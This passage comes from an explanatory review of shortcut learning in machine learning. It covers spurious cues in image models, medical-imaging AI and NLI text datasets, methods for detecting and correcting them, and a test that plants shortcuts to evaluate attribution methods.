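The logo clearly affected only CLIP. The fish results are harder to interpret. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 percentage points, but the network trained with labels also lost 2, which suggests that the pictures with people were somewhat harder to classify. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to do that. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing and faces help with that.

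The researchers also studied software that detects manufacturing defects after training only on pictures of defect-free products. One simple model, D2Neighbors, measures how much a new picture differs from the training pictures, and it relied partly on fine pixel noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking pictures, which smooths out that noise, the model missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

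Two simple repairs improved the models. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised CLIP's accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%. Blurring pictures before they reached D2Neighbors raised its F1 score under the new conditions to 0.93. Every system built on a corrected model could benefit, although removing CLIP's response to text could harm tasks that involve reading signs.

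Kauffmann and colleagues describe their work as the first to show that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. However, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every defect-detection model it examined relied on shortcuts in at least some cases. It reduced the problem by combining several models with different faults.

### Training a model to ignore a known cue

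Once developers have found a cue, they can delete or edit the affected pictures and retrain the model. This requires the full training set, can be expensive and may discard useful information. Several methods instead use explanations to correct the existing model.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalise a model for responding to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Their method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), adds a term to the training objective:

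Loss = classification loss + *λ* · Σ (mask × gradient)²

The mask is 1 for pixels in the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The gradient measures how the logarithm of the predicted probability changes with each pixel, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty falls only if the model becomes less sensitive to the marked pixels.

Someone has to mark the region in each affected picture, and no mask can isolate a tint that covers the whole image. The penalty also relies on plain gradients, which are close to zero where the score is flat, so it can miss a cue that has already pushed the score to its maximum.

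In other methods, an expert judges the model's explanations during training. Schramowski and colleagues built a system in which scientists correct a model by responding to its explanations. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), an image generator makes a small, realistic change to each training picture that reverses the classifier's decision, and the expert checks the new label. If the generator turns "not smiling" into "smiling" by changing the person's mouth, the expert accepts the new label, but if it only darkens a watermark, the expert keeps the label "not smiling". Developers then add the altered picture to the training set with its original label, so the model trains on an example in which relying on the watermark gives the wrong answer. They can repeat the process until the expert rarely disagrees with the classifier.

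CFKD can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, because its image generator creates them. The developer also doesn't have to name the cue. However, the method requires the generator and a reliable expert's time, and these demands grow quickly for tasks with many categories.

### Suppressing a learned direction

A concept activation vector can also show where to alter the model. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a step between two layers that replaces each picture's value along the unwanted direction with the average for pictures without the cue:

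*a*′ = *a* − *v* [*v* · (*a* − *z*)]

Here *a* is the layer's response, *v* is the concept direction with length 1, and *z* is the average response to pictures without the cue. If a picture scores 5 along the snow direction and snowless pictures average 1, the formula lowers its score by 4, to 1. Later layers then receive the same amount of "snow" for every picture.

Suppressing the direction that represents a cue inside the network is quick and may need no further training, but it also removes anything else represented along that direction. If the network represents white fur in nearly the same way as snow, suppressing snow could make it worse at recognising white huskies. A reactive version reduces this damage by applying the suppression only to some pictures, such as those that appear to contain the cue.

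Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) retrains the model with a penalty on its sensitivity along the unwanted direction. It resembles RRR, but the developer only has to label which pictures contain the cue, not mark where it is, so the method can also handle cues such as a change of brightness or colour. Because the model trains further, it can learn to use other evidence instead of the cue.

### Finding and correcting cues in medical images

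Pahde and colleagues combined these steps in a procedure called Reveal2Revise. It searches for suspicious patterns, builds a concept direction for each confirmed cue, corrects the model and tests it again. Their 2025 version reduces labelling work. An expert identifies a few pictures that contain the cue, the software ranks the rest by how strongly they match the cue's direction, and the expert checks the highest-ranked pictures. The corrected labels give a better direction for the next round.

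How well the ranking works depends heavily on the layer. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the researchers measured average precision, which approaches 1 when pictures with the cue come first. It was 0.16 in an early layer of one network and 0.87 in a later layer. The researchers also used the ranking to find pictures with cues that were missing from the existing labels.

To measure how well the repairs worked, the researchers took three datasets and added an artificial cue to some of the training pictures in one category of each. They drew a black circle on 20% of melanoma pictures, put a timestamp on 10% of pictures showing disease in the digestive tract, and brightened 10% of X-rays showing an enlarged heart. They then added the cue to test pictures from every category. The circle caused the original network to label 85% of skin lesions that were not melanoma as melanoma, compared with 2%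 without the circle.

The table shows accuracy on test pictures with the cue for ResNet50, a widely used image network.

| Inserted cue | No repair | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin | 28% | 51% | 76% |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 62% | 82% | 96% |
| Brightness, chest X-ray | 44% | Not tested | 79% |

On pictures without the cue, the networks scored 87%, 97% and 81% after their original training and 86%, 97% and 82% after the RR-ClArC repair, so their performance on these pictures barely changed. The repair was less complete for skin lesions, where the circle still reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points.

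The results varied between networks. In VGG16, an older design, RRR worked best against the timestamp, which has a clear location. P-ClArC made VGG16 much less accurate on ordinary X-rays, probably because it also suppressed useful information. On skin lesions, P-ClArC reduced VGG16's reliance on the circle the most but left accuracy poor, because the network had no chance to learn a better rule.

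In these tests, the researchers had inserted the cues themselves, so they knew exactly which pictures contained them and could make matching test pictures. A hospital would lack this advantage. The procedure also found real cues, including rulers and pacemakers, but the before-and-after accuracy figures cover only the artificial ones.

### Repairs that use no explanations

Other methods divide the data into groups by category and cue. For the wolf classifier, the groups would be wolves in snow, wolves without snow, huskies in snow and huskies without snow. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be low even if the model performs poorly on the small groups.

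Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) minimises the error of the worst-performing group. The snow detector from the earlier example scored 95% on average but got every wolf without snow wrong, so its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A classifier that recognised 90% of the animals in every group would have a lower average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of 90%. During training, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high errors. A large network can still memorise a few unusual pictures, so developers also have to limit how closely it fits the training data.

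Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, using equal numbers of pictures from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to recognise the animal and that the last layer gives too much weight to snow. The method is fast and simple, but the size of the smallest group limits how much data it can use. With only five wolves without snow and five huskies in snow, a balanced set has 20 pictures, five from each of the four groups.

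Both methods need to know the cue, as most of the explanation-based repairs do.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| RRR | The location of the cue in each affected picture |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Labels for the cue on a representative set of pictures |
| CFKD | An image generator and an expert to judge altered pictures |
| Group DRO | Category and cue labels for all training and validation pictures |
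| DFR | Category and cue labels for a smaller set that includes every group |

Another method, Just Train Twice, avoids labelling every training picture. It trains one model, treats the pictures that model misclassifies as likely members of neglected groups, and gives them more weight when training a second model.

### Which repairs do better

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR under difficult conditions. They used five image datasets, including faces, tissue samples and artificial squares. For four of these, they made training sets of only 800 images, with 8 in the smallest group. They ran each method that requires cue labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

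The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. It was hard to get usable labels from SpRAy when the cue was complex or very few pictures broke the correlation. Choosing settings for the repairs was also unreliable, because developers compare settings on a validation set, and this one had only two pictures from the smallest group. The measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

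This is useful evidence for small medical datasets, but it does not establish a general ranking of the methods. Bender was lead author on the paper that introduced CFKD. The comparison also applied Group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training. Delzer and Bender note that Group DRO and DFR performed well in earlier studies where even the smallest groups had hundreds of examples. Some independent benchmarks have found that ordinary training matches or beats specialised repairs.

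*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which also presents CFKD, concludes that other explanation-based repairs have not yet fulfilled their promise. One reason is that feature attribution can miss some shortcuts, such as a response to a geometric change in the picture. A developer with plenty of labelled exceptions can therefore reasonably start with DFR, which takes little compute and does not depend on a correct explanation.

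## What shortcuts have been uncovered in medical AI?

Most of the repairs described so far dealt with cues that researchers had inserted. In medical imaging, researchers have found many shortcuts that nobody planted. Hospitals differ in their equipment, their habits and the patients they treat, and these differences can leave traces in an X-ray or a skin photograph.

Most of the proof of these shortcuts came from external tests, comparisons between groups of patients, and edited images. Heat maps helped researchers work out which parts of an image might be the problem, but they played a smaller role than many retellings suggest, and several of the best-known cases did not depend on them.

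Most of the studies report a model's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

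A network trained on combined NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower when the two training sources were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher partly because the hospital an image came from helps to predict its label.

A program could exploit this without analyzing the lungs, by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If a share *a* of the pneumonia images and a share *b* of the others come from Mount Sinai, its AUC is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. In the full dataset these shares are about 91.5% and 20.1%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for such a program on their test images.

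The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The study's heat maps, which come from this network and not from the pneumonia detector, highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. However, covering the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes the pneumonia model as inferring the hospital from such markers, but the heat maps do not establish this.

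The best evidence that pneumonia detectors used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment with the training data. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
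|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training data, the better the networks did on images from familiar hospitals, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Indiana's patients and labelling methods also differed from those of the other hospitals, which could lower any model's score. But the network trained on balanced data scored almost as well in Indiana as on familiar hospitals, so these differences probably do not explain the other networks' large drops.

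Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the scanner's characteristics to predict pneumonia.

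### COVID-19 detectors and their borrowed images

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They made a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer differences between its positive and negative images.

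DeGrave's thesis contains a fuller version of the study. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish images, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first dataset. Nine other network designs also did much worse on outside data.

The gap remained when the researchers accounted for a difference in what "positive" meant in the two datasets, which could have caused it without any shortcut. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

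The external tests had shown that something was wrong. To find out what, the researchers used heat maps based on Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows from published figures, the corners of the image and the patient's shoulders.

The researchers then trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, which can be a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added or removed text markers and altered the image borders. The generators learned from the data without using the detector, so their changes show which cues were available but can't alone establish which ones the detector used. However, the detector usually gave the altered images the opposite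 label, so the changes included most of what it relied on.

Manual edits tested particular cues. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The detector's outputs, converted from log-odds into probabilities, changed as follows:

| Image | Probability of COVID-19 before | After swapping the marker |
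|---|---|---|
| Negative | About 1 in a million | Almost 50% |
| Positive | Over 99.99% | About 99% |

Both changes were much larger in log-odds than random swaps would produce. But the detector still classified the positive image as positive, so the marker was not its only evidence. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the predicted odds several hundredfold. Further edits on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the detector used both cues across the dataset.

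When the researchers cropped the text markers out of the images and retrained the networks, external performance did not improve, probably because many other cues remained. Networks did better when trained on a third dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. Their AUC on the first dataset was 0.80, compared with 0.70 before, although the third dataset had only about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish one.

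Even the external scores may overstate how well the detectors recognised disease. In both datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive, and networks could identify a patient's sex from the X-rays. A detector could therefore use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. A heat map would be unlikely to reveal this, because signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of the image.

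Several earlier papers on COVID-19 detectors had also included heat maps, but for only one to three X-rays, and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave recommends examining many images and involving medical experts, while acknowledging that this takes a lot of work.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a disease detector on it. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that each specialised in one image property could separate positive from negative cases. The sharpness and contrast networks could do so in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

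### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut without using heat maps or data from another hospital. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. Their image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Models using the same image features identified the type of scanner almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and could often predict whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority. A model given no image, only facts such as the scanner, department and priority, predicted fractures better than the image model, with an AUC of 0.89.

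To test whether the image model depended on such facts, the researchers paired each test image that showed a fracture with one that did not. They first chose the comparison images at random, then matched them on more and more characteristics. If fractures are equally common on every scanner in the test set, recognising the scanner no longer helps the model predict them.

| Characteristics matched | AUC for fracture |
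|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex would have missed the problem.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer characteristics to match. The first result therefore does not show that networks in general cannot detect hip fractures. Gale's model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more detail, whereas Badgeley's team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and then summarised its features in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so much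 of the evidence for a small fracture may already have been lost.

The case has since been misreported. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which introduced software for detecting shortcuts in April 2026, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" as an example. The models identified the scanner, not the fractures, with almost perfect accuracy.

### Chest drains and ink on the skin

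An external test may also miss a shortcut that comes from a standard treatment. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube to drain air from the chest. A model that detects the tube will recognise many of these patients, but only after a doctor has diagnosed and treated them.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined a dataset in which most X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (collapsed lung) showed a drain. The model it tested did far worse on patients without drains, who have the most to gain from detection, than it did overall. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have drains, and a model detects 95% of those but only half of the others. It finds 86 patients overall but misses half of those still waiting for treatment.

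Other hospitals use drains too, so the model's overall score might also be high there. Zech and colleagues warned that a model relying on a common medical practice could pass external tests and still be of little clinical use. The asthma error in the pneumonia risk models was hard to detect for the same reason.

Drains can also create a misleading difference in a model's performance between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used software that searches for groups of cases on which a model performs badly. The share of patients with drains differed between men and women, and so did the model's performance. After the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that drains caused much of the difference, though some of it may remain.

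Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink can become associated with skin cancer in training photographs. Researchers could test for this shortcut by adding ink to patients' skin, which changes the cue but not the mole, just as pasting the horse tag into a photograph of a car leaves the car unchanged. DeGrave describes a study in which investigators compared the outputs of a system approved for use in Europe before and after they applied the ink, and found that the system relied partly on the marking. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* also cites an experiment in which nearby markings led a network to rate several harmless moles as more suspicious, which significantly reduced the share of harmless moles it classified correctly.

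The evidence about rulers in skin photographs is weaker, because Pahde and colleagues did not measure how much the rulers they found affected accuracy.

Audits can also show that a model uses sensible evidence. In a thesis, DeGrave used generated images and expert judgement to examine several dermatology systems. The systems relied partly on detailed features that dermatologists also use, but often also on irrelevant ones, such as traces of how the photograph was taken.

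### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) wanted to show how easily shortcuts arise, so they chose tasks that made no medical sense and trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The news site ZME Science reported accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave each answer, since always choosing the more common answer can also produce a fairly high accuracy.

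A modest link between knees and diet can arise because patients at different clinics differ in background and habits, and networks can often identify the clinic from a knee X-ray. According to ZME Science, the networks still found such patterns after extensive processing to make the images more uniform.

The study is a useful warning about heat maps. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the bean predictions came with heat maps too. A heat map can highlight part of a knee for any prediction, even a meaningless one, and a reader who expects a medical reason might find one there. The map cannot show whether the highlighted area has any real connection to the answer.

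### Newer models and clinical use

*SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in pre-trained medical models, such as the one behind PubMedCLIP's false alarms, can spread to systems built on those models. *RoentMod*, published in March 2026, offers a way to test for such shortcuts by generating realistic changes to chest X-rays. Generating the changes extends the COVID-19 study's manual edits to many images, but the test depends on the generator changing only the intended feature.

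Recent evidence on models that work with both images and text shows their failures more clearly than the causes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that good average accuracy can conceal a sharp drop in performance on particular findings. This does not show that the models used shortcuts, since a model may be unable to recognise a disease. The researchers guarded against some of the earlier problems by using the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that differences in illness would not be mistaken for bias. They also repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because the usual dataset took its labels from written reports and included patients whom doctors had already treated.

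There is little public evidence that audits for shortcuts have changed which systems regulators approve or how doctors use them. In most audits, researchers examined models they had built or rebuilt themselves, so there was no product to withdraw. The skin-cancer system is an exception, as it already had European approval when the ink test revealed its fault. DeGrave and colleagues argued in 2020 that explainable AI should be required before clinical use. According to DeGrave's thesis, regulators had approved hundreds of medical systems based on machine learning by 2024, but careful use of explanation methods on clinical systems was still rare.

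The audits have had a clearer influence on research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from March 2025, identifies shortcuts as a major reason early COVID-19 models were unfit for clinical use, and provides free software for finding problems in a dataset before training. But even basic external testing is still uncommon in some areas. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review from August 2026, found that only nine studies (27%) had tested their models on independent data. Eight of the nine used the same outside dataset, which shares some of the original data's research procedures and patient characteristics. Another five claimed an external test but had only held back data from one clinic in the original project, which followed the same imaging rules as the others.

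## What shortcuts did annotators leave in text datasets?

The misleading cues in text datasets often came from the people paid to write the examples, whereas many of those in medical images came from scanners and hospital routines. The best-documented cases involve natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

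Researchers found most of these shortcuts without explanation methods. They hid part of the input to see whether a model could still answer, or wrote new examples on which the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Explanation methods came later, mainly to study shortcuts people already suspected.

### Guessing the label from half the input

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), released in 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI, released in 2018, used the same method with more varied premises, including fiction and telephone conversations.

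In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The three hypotheses are:

- *Entailment*: "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- *Neutral*: the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- *Contradiction*: the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

The first hypothesis leaves out the people's gender and gives only a minimum number, which is an easy way to write something that must be true. The second adds a motive that the caption cannot confirm, and the third uses "not". Someone who knew these habits could guess all three labels without seeing the caption.

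In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

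To find the words responsible, the researchers measured how strongly each word was associated with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) · *p*(label))]

The result, called pointwise mutual information, is zero if the word's presence doesn't change the probability of the label. Suppose a word appears in 300 hypotheses, 270 of them contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. Its score is log(0.90/0.33), or about 0.99. A word that appears only three times, always in contradictions, would score 1.10, although that could easily be chance. The researchers therefore added 100 to every count, which lowers the two scores to about 0.62 and 0.02.

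The words "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, "cat" probably because many of the photos showed dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. The instructions may have encouraged some of these word choices, because their sample entailment for a picture of two dogs in a field mentioned "animals outdoors". Each of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier had to combine many weak cues to reach its score. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer, which gave the classifier another cue.

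In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
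| SPR | Software filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Software replaced a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the network even beat the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%), so human writers are not the only source of such cues. A high score from the hypothesis alone can also reflect ordinary knowledge. For example, one SPR hypothesis states that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which is likely to be true whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge, unlike exploiting statistical quirks in a dataset, may be a legitimate part of understanding language.

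These tests show that a shortcut is available, but not how much a model that sees both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap, hidden by the overall score of 86.5%, suggests that the model relied partly on artefacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard examples, so the full model must also have learned something from the premises.

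Deleting the easy examples from the training data does not reliably remove shortcuts. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels.

### Sentences that share the same words

Word overlap is a shortcut that hiding the premise cannot reveal, because it depends on comparing the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With equal numbers of each label, a rule that labeled every such hypothesis as entailed would be right about 96% of the time it applied.

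McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three rules of this kind:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

The first rule works when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of the contradicting examples had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn to treat those separately and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

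The researchers built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis used only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses followed from their premises. The researchers tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, a language model first trained on a large amount of general text. All four were almost always right when the hypothesis followed. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

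The test was also fairly hard for people. Online participants averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' one-sided errors.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. After this training, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 84%. The researchers left some sentence types out of the added data to check whether the models had only memorised the templates. BERT handled several of these types correctly but scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses followed from them. The added data still contained many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

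### An argument test that BERT nearly passed

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions linking them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason might be that people can choose not to use it. The model must decide whether this argument assumes that other search engines redirect to Google or that they do not.

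Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on this task 20 times. Its best run scored 77%, only three percentage points below the average for untrained people. The researchers doubted that BERT had the world knowledge the task seemed to require, so they looked for cues in the wording.

The strongest cue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. On the test questions, the assumption with "not" was correct only 52% of the time. Choosing it and guessing otherwise would score less than 52% on the test, so BERT must have used other cues as well. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, its best run still scored 71%.

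Niven and Kao then showed BERT either the reason or the claim along with the assumptions. Its best score rose by four points with the reason and by two with the claim. They add these gains to the 71% BERT reached with the assumptions alone and conclude that cues account for the full 77%. This calculation is rough because it compares only the best runs. The median score fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when BERT also saw the reason.

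Their balanced test is much stronger evidence. For every question, they added a copy with the opposite claim, so that the other assumption became correct. A model given only the assumptions must give the same answer to both versions, so it scores exactly 50%. On the balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This applies to one model from 2018 that had only 1,210 arguments to learn from, and does not show whether later models can follow an argument. When the researchers balanced the training data too, BERT scored above chance, which they attributed to combinations of words in the claims and assumptions.

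### Tracing word overlap to the training examples

A heat map that scores each word separately is poorly suited to showing word overlap, because the cue is a relation between two sentences. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) instead applied influence functions to a BERT model trained on 10,000 MultiNLI examples. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction.

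First they checked the estimates by retraining the model without the 10% of examples that most supported a prediction. Confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6% on average, whereas removing a random 10% made almost no difference. They then examined predictions on HANS. In one pair, the premise was that the secretary had encouraged the manager, and the hypothesis was the same claim in different grammar. The model gave the right answer, but the most influential training examples were about unrelated subjects and were similar mainly in having a high overlap between premise and hypothesis. This suggests that the model based its answer on the overlap rather than on what the sentences meant.

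To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training examples:

Overlap ≈ *a* · influence² + *b* · influence + *c*

A positive *a* means that overlap is highest among the examples that most influenced the prediction, whether they supported or opposed it. The average *a* was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so overlap seemed to matter much less on ordinary text. The HANS average was almost the same when the model predicted that the hypothesis did not follow, so the model seemed to respond to overlap even when its answer went against the overlap rule.

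McCoy and colleagues had already proposed and tested the overlap shortcut, so this analysis added detail about a known cue. Han and colleagues warn that finding a cue in the influential examples does not prove that the model used it. The method also took about ten minutes per prediction, even with this small training set.

### Planting shortcuts to test feature attribution

Some text shortcuts do lie in particular words. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews, for instance, can largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Feature attribution should be able to expose this, but different methods often highlight different words in the same text. To find out which highlights to trust, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a procedure that plants a known shortcut:

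1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a special word that determines the label.
2. Insert it into copies of real texts, label them accordingly and add them to the original data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model is right on almost every new text with the shortcut, while the second can only guess.
5. Run each attribution method on the first model and see whether the planted words get the highest scores.

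The fourth step matters because a method should not be penalized for failing to highlight a word that the model did not use. In the experiments, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on texts with the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

The researchers used three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that counted only if another was present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label. They measured precision, the share of planted words among the top-ranked words. For a pair, they checked the top two words, so finding only one of the planted words gives a precision of 0.5. The table shows results for short film reviews with BERT and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

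| Attribution method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

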